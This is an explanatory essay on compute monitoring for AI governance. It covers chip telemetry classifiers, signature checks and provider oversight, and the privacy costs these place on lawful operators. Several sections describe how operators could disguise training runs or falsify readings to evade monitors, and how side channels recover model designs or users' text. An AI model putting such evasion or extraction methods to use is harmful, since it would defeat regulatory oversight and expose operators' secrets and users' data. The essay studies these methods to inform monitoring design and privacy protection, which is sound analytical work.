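# AI compute monitoring and the privacy of lawful operators

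## What is compute monitoring, and whom does it affect?

Compute monitoring means observing AI chips, or the data centres that house them, to find out what kind of work they are doing and how much. "Compute" means computing power. Governments are interested because the most capable AI models come from a small number of very large computations, and a government that wants to restrict those computations, or just be informed of them, needs a way to detect them. The idea in its present form goes back to two proposals. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips log traces of their activity for inspectors to check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the companies that rent out chips do the checking. Under either scheme, most operators, meaning whoever runs work on the chips, are breaking no rules.

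### Training, inference and thresholds

An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at once. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights, and the chip's work with a model consists almost entirely of multiplying grids of those numbers. In inference, the everyday use of a finished model, the chip runs an input such as a user's question through the weights to produce an output, leaving the weights unchanged. This is called a forward pass. Training starts with a forward pass on an example from the training data, then adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error. The chip adjusts the weights and moves on to the next examples. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward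 pass, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on it. This difference helped the paper's classifier distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each chip holds a slice of the model's weights, and the chips constantly exchange results to keep the slices synchronized. Producing a single answer with a finished model, which is called inference, takes a tiny fraction of that compute, but the total across all answers is large. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute most AI compute to inference and cite an earlier estimate of 90% for Amazon's cloud business.

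Rules on training usually apply above a compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government from October 2023 until its rescission in January 2025. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then assess risks, carry out adversarial testing and report incidents, in addition to providing the ordinary documentation. The Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. That is above the EU threshold and well below the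 former American one. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU duties since 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

Shavit puts the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running constantly at that rate, 10,000 of the chips would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and under 12 days to reach 10²⁵.

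Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to track, whereas chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to sell and an outsider can count. An outsider can also calculate what the chips are capable of. A large cluster draws enough power to be hard to hide, and only a handful of companies can make advanced chips. The weak point of the argument is that compute is only a proxy for danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts do, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and better algorithms lower the compute needed for any given ability each year. A regulator who worries about a fixed ability, rather than whatever is newest, will therefore feel pressure to lower the compute threshold, and each lowering brings more ordinary operators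 within its scope.

### Checking through the chips

Shavit describes a Verifier, who wants to know whether anyone has broken a training rule, and a Prover, who operates the chips and will cheat only if it can still look compliant. At random moments the chip's firmware, the low-level software supplied by its maker, pauses the chip and copies the slice of weights in its memory. The operator stores the copy, and the firmware records a hash of it, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only that copy. The timing must be random because an operator who knew the moment in advance could swap in innocent weights. The operator also keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings, and versions of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors pick chips at random from a directory of owners, check them for tampering, read the hashes and ask for the transcripts that account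 for them.

The operator loads those transcripts onto a "trusted cluster", a set of machines that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The inspectors never read the transcripts directly. Instead, the two parties use the cluster to rerun a few segments of the training and check that the results are close to the saved weights. They can also test there whether the run obeyed the rule, and only the verdict has to leave the cluster.

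The number of inspections needed depends on the fraction *q* of an operator's chips that would, on inspection, yield a snapshot from a forbidden run. The chance that *n* random inspections find at least one such snapshot is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Shavit applied this formula to an operator with 100,000 H100s, each logging a snapshot every ten days on average. A run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year would occupy about 4,000 of the chips, and some 60 inspections a year would have a 90% chance of catching it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A run that size would occupy only ten chips, and catching it would take 24,300 inspections. A high threshold therefore burdens lawful operators less, because fewer of them fall under the rule and inspectors have to open far fewer machines to enforce it.

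Shavit acknowledged gaps in the design. No one had a secure method for proving that a transcript was genuine. He also saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing exempt work on the same hardware, such as climate modelling. Until someone found one, he wrote, some chips would have to go without the logging firmware. He noted in a footnote that a single slice of weights doesn't reveal the size of the training run it came from, so an operator would have to keep and report transcripts for every run that touched an inspected chip, however small. Companies that never come near the threshold would therefore have much of the same paperwork as companies with runs near or above it.

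### Checking through the provider

Most AI developers rent their chips from a compute provider, typically a cloud company. Governments already rely on private intermediaries in other industries, such as banks that check who their customers are and airlines that check passengers. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers. As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would retain high-level information about who used how much compute. As verifiers, they would confirm a customer's identity and check that the type and size of the work match what the customer declared. As enforcers, they would slow, suspend or cut off a customer who has broken a rule.

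Reporting to the government is a separate step. They argue that in many cases a provider should hold the information and hand it over only in response to a legal demand or a suspected violation, though regulators might require advance notice of very large runs. They also argue that the scheme requires little new data collection, because providers already collect most of the necessary data for billing and maintenance.

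Heim and colleagues want these measures to apply only to the few customers able to build the most advanced models, not to the vast majority of workloads. But their own account gives reason to doubt that the scope would stay that narrow. They point out that a developer could split a large run among several providers to stay under the threshold at each, and that records of smaller customers could help expose this. They add that spreading a next-generation run thinly enough would take more than ten providers, which few developers could arrange unnoticed. If they are right, the case for watching small customers is considerably weaker.

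A lawful operator has to trust different things under the two schemes. Shavit's relies on cryptography and physical inspection and is meant to work even if a government cheats, but it needs new firmware and a proof method that did not exist. The provider scheme could begin with current tools, but the operator has to trust a company.

### Tenants and owners

Who monitors an operator depends on whether it rents or owns its chips. Rahman and Tajdari make the same distinction when they describe who might try to evade a monitor.

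A tenant that rents compute controls its own software, but the provider controls the machine underneath and can read a chip's power draw without asking. Providers already collect much of this data to maintain the machines and bill accurately. Monitoring changes what the data is used for and where it may go next. Heim and colleagues observe that many leading AI companies either run large clouds or have close partnerships with the firms that do. A young AI company may therefore be renting from a competitor or a competitor's business partner. Cloud customers already want assurance that their provider is not taking their intellectual property, and a legal duty to classify their work gives the provider a reason to examine that work more closely.

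When an owner runs its own data centre, a regulator has to monitor it from outside. Under an international agreement, a treaty body or a rival government could do the monitoring. The owner controls all the software on its machines, so the regulator needs either hardware that the owner cannot tamper with or inspectors on site. Monitoring lets an outsider see information about the owner's computing that only the owner saw before. Heim and colleagues would add whistleblower schemes and direct inspections, because a company that is both developer and provider has a strong incentive to hide its own misconduct.

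Compute providers can both monitor their tenants and be monitored themselves, because a regulator that depends on them has to oversee them, for instance through spot checks on the clusters they declare.

### What "privacy" covers

Privacy has several meanings in this debate. For AI developers it mostly means protecting trade secrets: a model's architecture (its internal design), the scale of a training run, and the pace of research, such as how often a laboratory starts large runs and how soon it abandons them. Sastry and colleagues note that leading laboratories increasingly withhold even the amount of compute behind their main models. A competitor who learned that amount would know how much money it takes to catch up. Even within a laboratory, only a select group of employees knows some of these details.

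Monitoring may also reveal business patterns, which concern any operator, including one that has never trained a model. An hourly record of how busy the chips are may indicate how much business a company has, when demand peaks and whether it is growing. Cloud companies release little about the location, capacity and operation of their large data centres, partly for security.

The third kind is personal data. When a patient types symptoms into a chatbot, the request runs as inference on an operator's chips. Rules on training are not aimed at such requests, but inference takes most of the compute, so a monitor covering the whole data centre also covers the chips that handle them. Power and temperature readings do not contain the patient's words, whereas identity checks on customers directly collect personal data, including names, identity documents and internet addresses.

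Only that last kind is privacy in the sense that applies to people, and data protection law draws the same line. Heim and colleagues point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects natural persons and places fewer limits on data about companies. They see this as an advantage for monitoring, which mainly targets corporations, but it leaves company secrets more dependent on trade-secret law, contracts and what the monitor collects in the first place. Some company information is valuable because others lack it, and disclosure can permanently destroy that value. Sastry and colleagues warn that leaks from a regulator could speed the spread of dangerous capabilities and worsen the race between developers, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

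### The lawful majority

Nearly everything a monitor would observe is lawful, including inference, scientific computing on the same chips, and training below the threshold. Under a reporting duty, even training above the threshold is lawful once the developer has reported it. Shavit says that training a beneficial model and training a dangerous one use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The readings therefore don't separate lawful work from unlawful work, and a monitor has to look at both to find the unlawful work.

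Compute monitoring can burden operators who break no rules. It can expose their work if the readings reveal more than the regulator needs to answer its question. False alarms bring inquiries and perhaps a suspended account. Operators may also have to pay for compliance, which Shavit thought they would accept far more readily at 1% of their spending on compute than at 20%. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that hardware built to monitor the largest developers could also be used to surveil people who use such chips for legitimate ends.

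Supporters of monitoring have their own reason to care about operators' privacy. Rahman and Tajdari write that governments are more likely to adopt governance measures that are "robust against evasion and preserve the privacy of law-abiding monitored parties". This political claim is plausible, but they make it in the impact statement of an engineering paper and cite no evidence for it.

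## How does a classifier recognise AI training?

Since Shavit's proposal, researchers have built workload classifiers that can usually tell training from exempt work on the same chips, at least in laboratory tests. A workload classifier is a statistical model that labels a chip's work as training, inference or something other than AI. It does this using telemetry, a series of readings of how the hardware is behaving, such as how much power it draws or how full its memory is. These classifiers are content-agnostic, meaning they do not directly read weights, data, prompts or code.

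Earlier work on the problem was meant to help people run data centres, not to enforce rules on them. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published hand-labelled records of AI training jobs from an MIT computing cluster, along with baseline classifiers, and invited other researchers to improve on them. Every labelled job was a training job, so the classifiers only had to tell training jobs apart from one another. A regulator has to distinguish training from all other uses of chips, and some operators may not want their training found.

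### From readings to a verdict

The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari published in June 2026 starts from nine NVML counters, the readings that Nvidia chips report through the NVIDIA Management Library. They cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the data flowing in and out over PCIe, the link between the chip and the rest of the computer. Monitoring software samples all nine once a second without measurably slowing the chip, and every Nvidia chip since the 2016 Pascal generation supports this.

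The software then cuts the recording into windows. Most of the published results use 30-second windows, starting every 15 seconds. Each window holds 270 numbers, thirty readings from each of nine counters, which the software condenses into 166 summary figures called features. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, thirteen for each counter, such as the mean, the minimum and the quartiles. One of the thirteen is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which measures how much a counter's readings vary relative to their average.

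Another fifteen features are autocorrelations, which compare a counter with a copy of itself shifted by 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds. If a chip's power draw rises and falls every ten seconds, the record matches its copy at a shift of ten seconds but not at five. The remaining features include how steeply memory use rises, how soon it levels off, the share of time the chip is idle, and the strongest repeating cycle in its power draw.

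A random forest turns the features into a label by combining the results of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests. For example, a tree might first test whether the power varies by less than a tenth of its mean, then whether memory use is flat, and end at "inference". An algorithm chooses the tests using windows whose true labels the researchers already know. A single tree tends to memorise its examples, including their quirks, so the algorithm builds 400 trees, each from a random sample of the windows, and chooses each test from about 13 randomly selected features out of the 166. If 340 of the 400 trees labelled a window as training, the estimated probability of training would be roughly 0.85.

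Rahman and Tajdari use two forest classifiers in sequence. The first uses all the features to separate AI work from everything else. If the work is AI, the second separates training from inference, using features that exclude the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. A power draw typical of training on one chip may be typical of inference on a bigger one, so a forest that relied on watts would mostly learn which chips its examples came from. Without the levels, it has to rely on patterns in how the readings change over time.

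The last step is to choose a threshold, the probability of training above which the monitor raises a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for hidden training to set it low and accept more false alarms, and a compute provider to set it high to avoid bothering legitimate customers. Because the threshold can be changed without retraining the classifier, two authorities could run the same software on the same readings and treat the same lawful operator quite differently.

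The forest reached 98.2% accuracy, compared with 89.8% on the same data for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The gap suggests that much of the information is in combinations of features. For example, steady power may mean something different when memory use is climbing than when it is flat. The type of forest hardly mattered, as another method that combines many trees came within a tenth of a percentage point.

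### Why training stands out

Rahman and Tajdari emphasise the extra energy that the backward pass takes for the same amount of text, because an operator can spread it out or train less but cannot eliminate it. They also cite a 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which found that inference uses less power than training. But a monitor that reads only power and temperature doesn't measure how much text the chip has processed, so it cannot calculate the energy used per unit of text. A chip running inference at full load can also look much like one training at full load.

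Rahman and Tajdari measured how closely other workloads can resemble training. They looked at the amount of arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory, and worked out the range that training occupies on an Nvidia H100. Of the 286 configurations they ran that involved no training, 101 fell inside that range. The closest match was prefill, the phase in which a language model reads the user's prompt. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once, which is nearly the same calculation as training's forward pass. Decoding, the phase in which the model writes its answer piece by piece, spends far more of its time fetching data from memory and falls outside the range. An average taken at one moment therefore can't separate training from inference, so the classifier needs to use how the readings change over time.

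Training has a distinctive rhythm because it repeats a cycle of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update that adjusts the weights. The update touches many weights but does little arithmetic on each, so memory speed limits it and the processor is relatively idle. Inference has no such step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 and found that the update was the most recognisable part of training.

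In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the optimiser update appears as a brief, deep dip in the current signal. They measured the dip's depth as 1 − *m*/*M*, where *M* is the signal's median strength over a five-second recording and *m* is its lowest 20-millisecond average. Forward and backward passes are fairly flat and give a value near zero, while an update generally gives a larger one. They treated a dip as a sign of training if its depth exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 depending on how they had trained the classifier. The signal also weakens when a chip is idle, so they required more than half of its power during the dip to lie below 10 kilohertz. Optimiser updates meet this condition, whereas an idle chip produces mostly high-frequency noise.

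A counter that updates once a second can't show this dip directly, because it can't faithfully record any cycle shorter than two seconds, and a full training cycle on the H200 could take little more than one. The NVML classifier has to rely on slower signs of the same activity, such as how steady the power is over half a minute and how memory fills up at the start of a job, and it works somewhat better than this limit would suggest.

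Large training runs also produce a pattern in the traffic between chips. Each chip holds a slice of the weights and must collect the other slices to do its part of the calculation. After the backward pass, the chips add together their separate estimates of how the weights should change, and each keeps the part for its own slice. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier learned to recognise both exchanges in models of 7 to 70 billion weights. However, none of their nine counters measures NVLink, the direct connection between Nvidia chips that carries this traffic. The classifier must have detected the pattern indirectly, presumably through pauses and surges in the counters' readings.

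Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of ways to check compliance with a treaty, are more doubtful about traffic within a server. They note that it may not be useful for telling training from inference, because inference on large models also splits the work across chips. They are also sceptical of using the size of a job, because under a treaty the operator is in effect the only customer and decides how to divide up its own work. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that traffic within a server does help, but those results come from machines with at most eight chips.

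### How well the standard counters work

Rahman and Tajdari built and tested the classifier using 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to the B200, a data-centre chip with 192 gigabytes. The runs took about 117 chip-hours. Training accounted for 867 runs, including 421 that the researchers disguised. Another 352 were inference, mostly with language models. The remaining 185 covered scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, video processing and idle chips.

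The researchers divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been used for testing. They kept all the windows from one run in the same group so that the classifier could not score well merely by matching a window to its near-identical neighbour. The 98.2% accuracy is the average over these tests. The classifier caught 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged a small share of the others. Shortening the window from 30 seconds to five barely changed the accuracy.

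A regulator could not collect examples from every type of chip in use, so the classifier would need to work on unfamiliar hardware. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of their nine chip models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. It was right every time on eight of the nine and at least 99.4% of the time on the B200. When they trained it on only one chip model, it did much worse on the others, and its accuracy often fell below 50% when the training data came from a consumer chip and the test data from a data-centre chip. The classifier seems to need examples from a variety of chips to work on unfamiliar ones.

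The transfer test changes the chip more than the programs, because the researchers drew on one catalogue of workloads for all their hardware. A lawful operator would more often be running a program the classifier's makers had never tried. Another test is a better guide to that case. Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on all but one of the ordinary workloads, then tested it on the one they had left out. Average accuracy was 97.6%.

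Rahman and Tajdari repeated the test with disguised training runs, each time training the classifier on every family of disguise except one and testing it on the missing one. The mean detection rate was 95.2% over 18 families, and 92.2% when they added two more whose designers could study the classifier's inner workings. Detection was lower for some disguises, falling to 43% in the worst unseen case. Gargiulo and Kulp give the mean over all 20 families as 98.2% instead of 92.2%, mistakenly using Rahman and Tajdari's general accuracy figure.

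All of this depends on accurate counters. Rahman and Tajdari checked the power reading on a desktop computer against a wall meter, second by second. Across 13 ordinary workloads, including idling, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to an extra 0.97 watts at the wall. The test did not cover whether an operator could falsify the reading, and their results assume that protection against this already exists.

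Rahman and Tajdari's catalogue of workloads left out some of the work that lawful operators do most: inference servers handling many users at once, data-processing pipelines and predictive analytics. The accuracy figures therefore don't cover a large part of what a deployed monitor would have to label. They also tested only Nvidia chips released since 2020, and none from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon.

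### Other signals from the same chip

A monitor could instead take much more detailed readings. Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Wave*, use a profiler, a tool programmers normally use to find out why code runs slowly. It counts what happens inside each small program the chip runs. Rahman and Tajdari put the slowdown from profiling at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a one-minute task would take 13 to 54 minutes. No data centre could run that way continuously, although a short spot check might be bearable.

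Wave also has a different purpose, which is to check the size of a model in service. A customer paying for a large model could use it, for example, to make sure the provider has not substituted a smaller one. The paper's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes a test of this on models of known size. The software should accept the claim that a model is at least three-quarters of its known size and reject the claim that it is at least a quarter larger. Rahman and Tajdari credit Wave with 87% to 93% accuracy in identifying kinds of inference, and they rightly warn against comparing that directly with their own figure. For a rule about training, Wave would collect more information than the regulator needs and place a far greater burden on the operator.

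An operator in full control of the machine may be able to alter the readings from both the profiler and the NVML counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a method that does not require trusting the chip or the computer that houses it. A verifier sends the chip puzzles of known difficulty and times the answers. In one kind of puzzle, the chip must search for an input *x* whose hash falls below a target number. If each guess succeeds with probability *p*, the search takes 1/*p* guesses on average, so the verifier knows roughly how long an idle chip should need. A chip that is busy with other work takes longer. On an Nvidia T4, answers slowed when a small language model was running on the same chip, and slowed further with a larger one.

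In another test, the verifier fills part of the chip's memory with random data, then at unpredictable moments asks for a calculation that requires reading it. An operator who had moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model would have to fetch it back over a slower link. The delay is about *S*/*B*, where *S* is the amount of data and *B* is the speed of the link, so 40 gigabytes over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second would add 0.8 seconds. The memory test runs only occasionally, whereas continuous puzzles use power and processor time that the operator has paid for.

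Monfared and colleagues measure how occupied a chip is. In their experiments the competing work was inference, which delayed the answers just as one would expect training to. The technique could help confirm that a chip meant to be idle is idle. A regulator can't use it to tell whether a busy chip is being used to break a rule on training, so on its own it would be little help to an operator whose chips are busy with lawful work.

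Gargiulo and Kulp avoid the operator's software by measuring from outside. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the H200's power cables. Their monitor therefore uses a side channel, a physical signal from which an observer can infer something about a computation. The probe registers only changes faster than about 34 times a second, so it misses a steady current. It gives one fast signal, which they sampled ten million times a second, instead of nine slow readings.

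They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings. Of these, 680 were of 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three forms of training. The other 250 were of 25 non-AI workloads. The classifier again consisted of two random forests in sequence, this time with 30 features, 22 of which describe how the signal's power divides among frequencies. None of the 30 depends on the absolute strength of the current. Gargiulo and Kulp always tested on language models they had left out of the training data, and the classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Labelling every recording "training" would have been 55% accurate.

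To see how much the fast sampling mattered, they then kept only one sample in every 256, and accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%. Almost all of the signal's power lies below 20 kilohertz, and the phases of training differ most below 200 hertz, so most of the sampling speed was unnecessary. But the reduced signal still has about 38,000 samples a second, so the experiment doesn't show whether measuring the current once a second would be enough.

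Two features of the design favour the classifier. First, Gargiulo and Kulp arranged the training runs so that every recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, which distinguishes training from inference. A real training step on a large model might last longer than a five-second recording. Second, all of their inference runs consisted of prefill-style forward passes, with no decoding. Prefill is the form of inference most like training, which makes the test harder in one way, but a chatbot's chips also spend time decoding, and the recordings don't include it. All the measurements came from one physical chip.

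### Checking declared work instead

A classifier needs examples of training, preferably including every way someone might disguise it. A signature check learns only what permitted work looks like. The operator declares what its chips will be doing, and the verifier records them doing it, then flags anything that departs from those recordings. Scher and Thiergart discussed the approach as a possibility, and Kimpson tested it in November with a current probe on one H200 (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026).

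Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. The declared work was prefill, decoding and idling. The runs also included undisguised training, training disguised in five ways, and non-AI work. Every AI run used the same small language model, which has 168 million weights. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and computed 25 features for each, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp.

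Instead of a random forest, Kimpson used an isolation forest, which requires no labels. Each of its 500 trees repeatedly splits the windows at a random value of a random feature until each window is on its own. An unusual window takes fewer splits to isolate than one that resembles many others, so the number of splits gives a score for how unlike the declared work a window is. He built the forest from declared work alone, then scored separate recordings of declared work and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. An alarm required three out of five consecutive windows to exceed the threshold.

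The forest flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows in every disguised group, although Kimpson had given it no examples of training. He also ran it continuously over a separate day of recordings, in which he had hidden episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. He counted 47 of these as detections even though an alarm was already on when the episode began.

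The margin was narrow, with scores for declared work running from 0.39 to 0.68 and scores for everything else from 0.66 to 0.71. The only overlap came from the first few seconds of each decoding run. However, the test involved only one small model on one chip. An operator serving dozens of models to changing users would have much more varied declared work, and Kimpson did not test the method under those conditions.

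Kimpson also fitted a classifier to labelled recordings from the same chip. It detected the same 188 episodes and did nearly as well on the disguised windows, except for one group in which its weakest run fell to 76%. The signature check's advantage is therefore less its accuracy than that the verifier needs to know less in advance. Two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp were less dependable. They gave opposite results on some of Kimpson's recordings, even though the recordings came from the same model of chip. Kimpson's equipment sampled more slowly and filtered the signal differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, a verifier who installed either classifier could not have predicted how it would behave.

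The hard part of a signature check is building the reference, the set of recordings that represents declared work. Kimpson deliberately left kinds of declared work out of it. When idling was missing from all the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm almost all the time the chip was idle, a nuisance the verifier would notice. When idling was missing from the recordings used to build the forest but present in those used to set the threshold, the idle windows scored as highly unusual and pushed the threshold up. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes and stayed quiet during declared work, as a working monitor would. Kimpson's remedy is to run known training from time to time and confirm that the monitor flags it. An operator could also spoil the reference by training while the verifier records it. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording, and do so over several days because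 the readings drift.

All this requires more of a lawful operator than a classifier does. The operator has to tell the verifier about every kind of work it intends to run and let the verifier record each one on its own chips, whereas a classifier can start without any declaration.

An alarm from a classifier means that the work resembles training, whereas one from a signature check means only that the work was not on the list. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, his signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier never raised an alarm. A higher score on the signature check didn't indicate that training was more likely, because open training, hidden training and non-AI work all scored within the same narrow band.

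An alarm does not prove that anyone has trained a model. Kimpson included runs that carried out every step of training but discarded every update, and the signature check flagged those too. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the regular beat of training in the simulated power draw of a whole building. Their method also detects a schedule that resembles training, whatever happens to the weights. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts inspectors to investigate but does not by itself establish a violation. The operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from its plan. Under a signature check, a lawful operator that starts a new physics simulation without declaring it would have to explain itself to the verifier, even though the simulation involves no AI.

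## What else do the same measurements reveal about lawful work?

Rahman and Tajdari call their monitor privacy-preserving and content-agnostic. They argue that a regulator can use the NVML counters to tell whether a chip is training a model "without any access to the semantic content being processed". They think this matters most in shared clouds, where inspecting proprietary information would raise legal and ethical objections.

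That description of what the monitor reads is accurate, but Rahman and Tajdari did not test what else someone could work out from the readings. Security researchers have studied that question for years, usually by imagining a spy, and Rahman and Tajdari cite some of this work as evidence that physical signals can identify a workload. In one paper they cite, *Can one hear the shape of a neural network*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2022) recovered a network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. That result is encouraging for detecting training, but it should worry an operator whose network structure is a trade secret.

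### Collected, inferable and reported

Collected information is whatever the monitor records, in this case nine readings a second from each chip, or 777,600 per chip per day. Inferable information is whatever someone with the record could work out from it, given enough skill and examples to compare it with. Reported information is the part the monitor sends to the verifier. The term "content-agnostic" describes only what a monitor collects.

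Suppose the monitor reported only whether a chip was training during each 30-second window. With a new window every 15 seconds, that makes 5,760 answers per chip per day. The answers contain no power or temperature readings, but they show when each training job started and stopped, to within about half a minute. If the monitor reported one answer a month, the verifier would learn far less, but the full record might still exist. An employee could leak it, a court could order its release, or someone could analyse it years later with better methods.

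Inferences also depend on the observer's access. In the security research, the attackers are mostly strangers who share a chip with their target or stand near it. A verifier would have permission to measure every chip for months, but it would normally take measurements less often than an attacker and could not choose what the chip does.

### Recognising the model

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which relate each word to the others, and the developer chooses the number of layers and heads. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) investigated whether those choices can be inferred from a chip's power draw and temperature. They read both about seven times a second while an Nvidia A40, a data-centre chip, ran a model for two minutes. The readings came from Nvidia's standard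 tools and required no administrator rights.

Researchers trained a classifier on labelled recordings of eight publicly available language models from four families, then tested it on the same models. It identified the right family 89% of the time on average. Four of the eight models belonged to one family, so always guessing that family would have been right half the time. In the two families with more than one model, further classifiers identified the number of heads or layers every time. For eight image-recognition models, accuracy was 85% for the family and 100% for the number of heads. Running other work on the chip at the same time lowered accuracy only slightly.

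The method works because larger models draw more power and heat the chip faster. Chaudhuri and colleagues also showed that a spy could use the recovered settings to attack the original models. They built substitute models with those settings, and images designed to fool the substitutes also fooled the originals 93% of the time on average.

The classifier only had to choose among models that had appeared in its training data. The largest had about three billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model, and the researchers let the chip cool to 28°C before each recording. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could work out an unfamiliar design from a power trace, so a laboratory with a new architecture has more protection than the headline figure suggests. An operator running a well-known public model has less protection, which might matter to a company that advertises its own model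 but serves a free one.

Several readings together can identify a program better than any one of them alone. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool* (2026) scores how well an observer could identify programs on an ordinary computer from different readings, on a scale from 0 to 1 where guessing would score about 0.125. Clock speeds alone scored 0.787, temperatures 0.726 and graphics-chip power 0.709, but all the readings together scored 0.958. Blurring the temperatures barely helped, because the other readings still contained much of the same information. Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters include power, temperature and clock speed, so removing any one of these might protect an operator less than it seems.

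Traffic between the chip and the rest of the computer, which their counters also cover, can identify a model too. In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues used Nvidia's multi-instance GPU feature, which divides one chip into partitions for different customers. While a language model ran in one partition, they read the traffic over the PCIe link from another every 20 milliseconds. Their classifier picked the right model out of twelve 93.75% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. However, the models were using weight offloading, which keeps moving weights between the chip and the computer's main memory because the whole model doesn't fit on the chip. An operator with enough memory on the chip doesn't need to do this and would produce much less traffic.

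Outside sensors can pick up more detail. In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded the electromagnetic signals that consumer graphics chips give off while running neural networks. They recorded from up to six metres away and report that the method also works through walls. They estimated the networks' settings with 94.0% accuracy, which is closer to a true reconstruction than the multiple-choice tests, and the method requires no access to the operator's machines. Others could still use such sensors even if a regulator chose not to.

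### From the model to its users

The studies discussed so far concern trade secrets. Others examine whether measurements of a chip could reveal something about the people using the model, which would also raise concerns about personal privacy.

Much of this work concerns the mixture-of-experts design, which many large language models use. Each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them. The choice depends on the token and the text around it, so a record of the choices can help identify the text.

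Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that a decoder can reconstruct most of a text from the expert choices a model makes while processing it. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 24 layers, each of which sends a token to four of its 32 experts. They trained the decoder on 100 million tokens of web text and the matching expert choices, then gave it only the choices for new 32-token passages. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that considered each token separately recovered 63.1%.

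Expert choices can reveal so much because they can carry far more information than is needed to identify a token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to about 15 bits, and 24 layers can carry up to 363. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the real total at no more than 206 bits, because some experts are chosen more often than others. Picking one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. The choices in different layers overlap, so not all of the surplus is information about the token, but the margin is large.

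They assumed that the observer already had the complete list of choices and examples from the same model. They did not extract the list from a chip's power draw, and they tested only short passages. Kulp and Gargiulo also co-wrote the current-probe study, which describes NVML telemetry as privacy-preserving. That description is consistent with these results because the NVML counters don't report which experts a model uses.

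Other measurements can reveal part of a lawful operator's work. In *MoEcho* (2025), Ding, Xu and colleagues used an Nvidia profiling tool to learn how much work each expert in a mixture-of-experts model did on a running chip. With a separate technique, they recovered most of the order in which the model used its experts. This required much more detailed access to the chip than a power reading provides.

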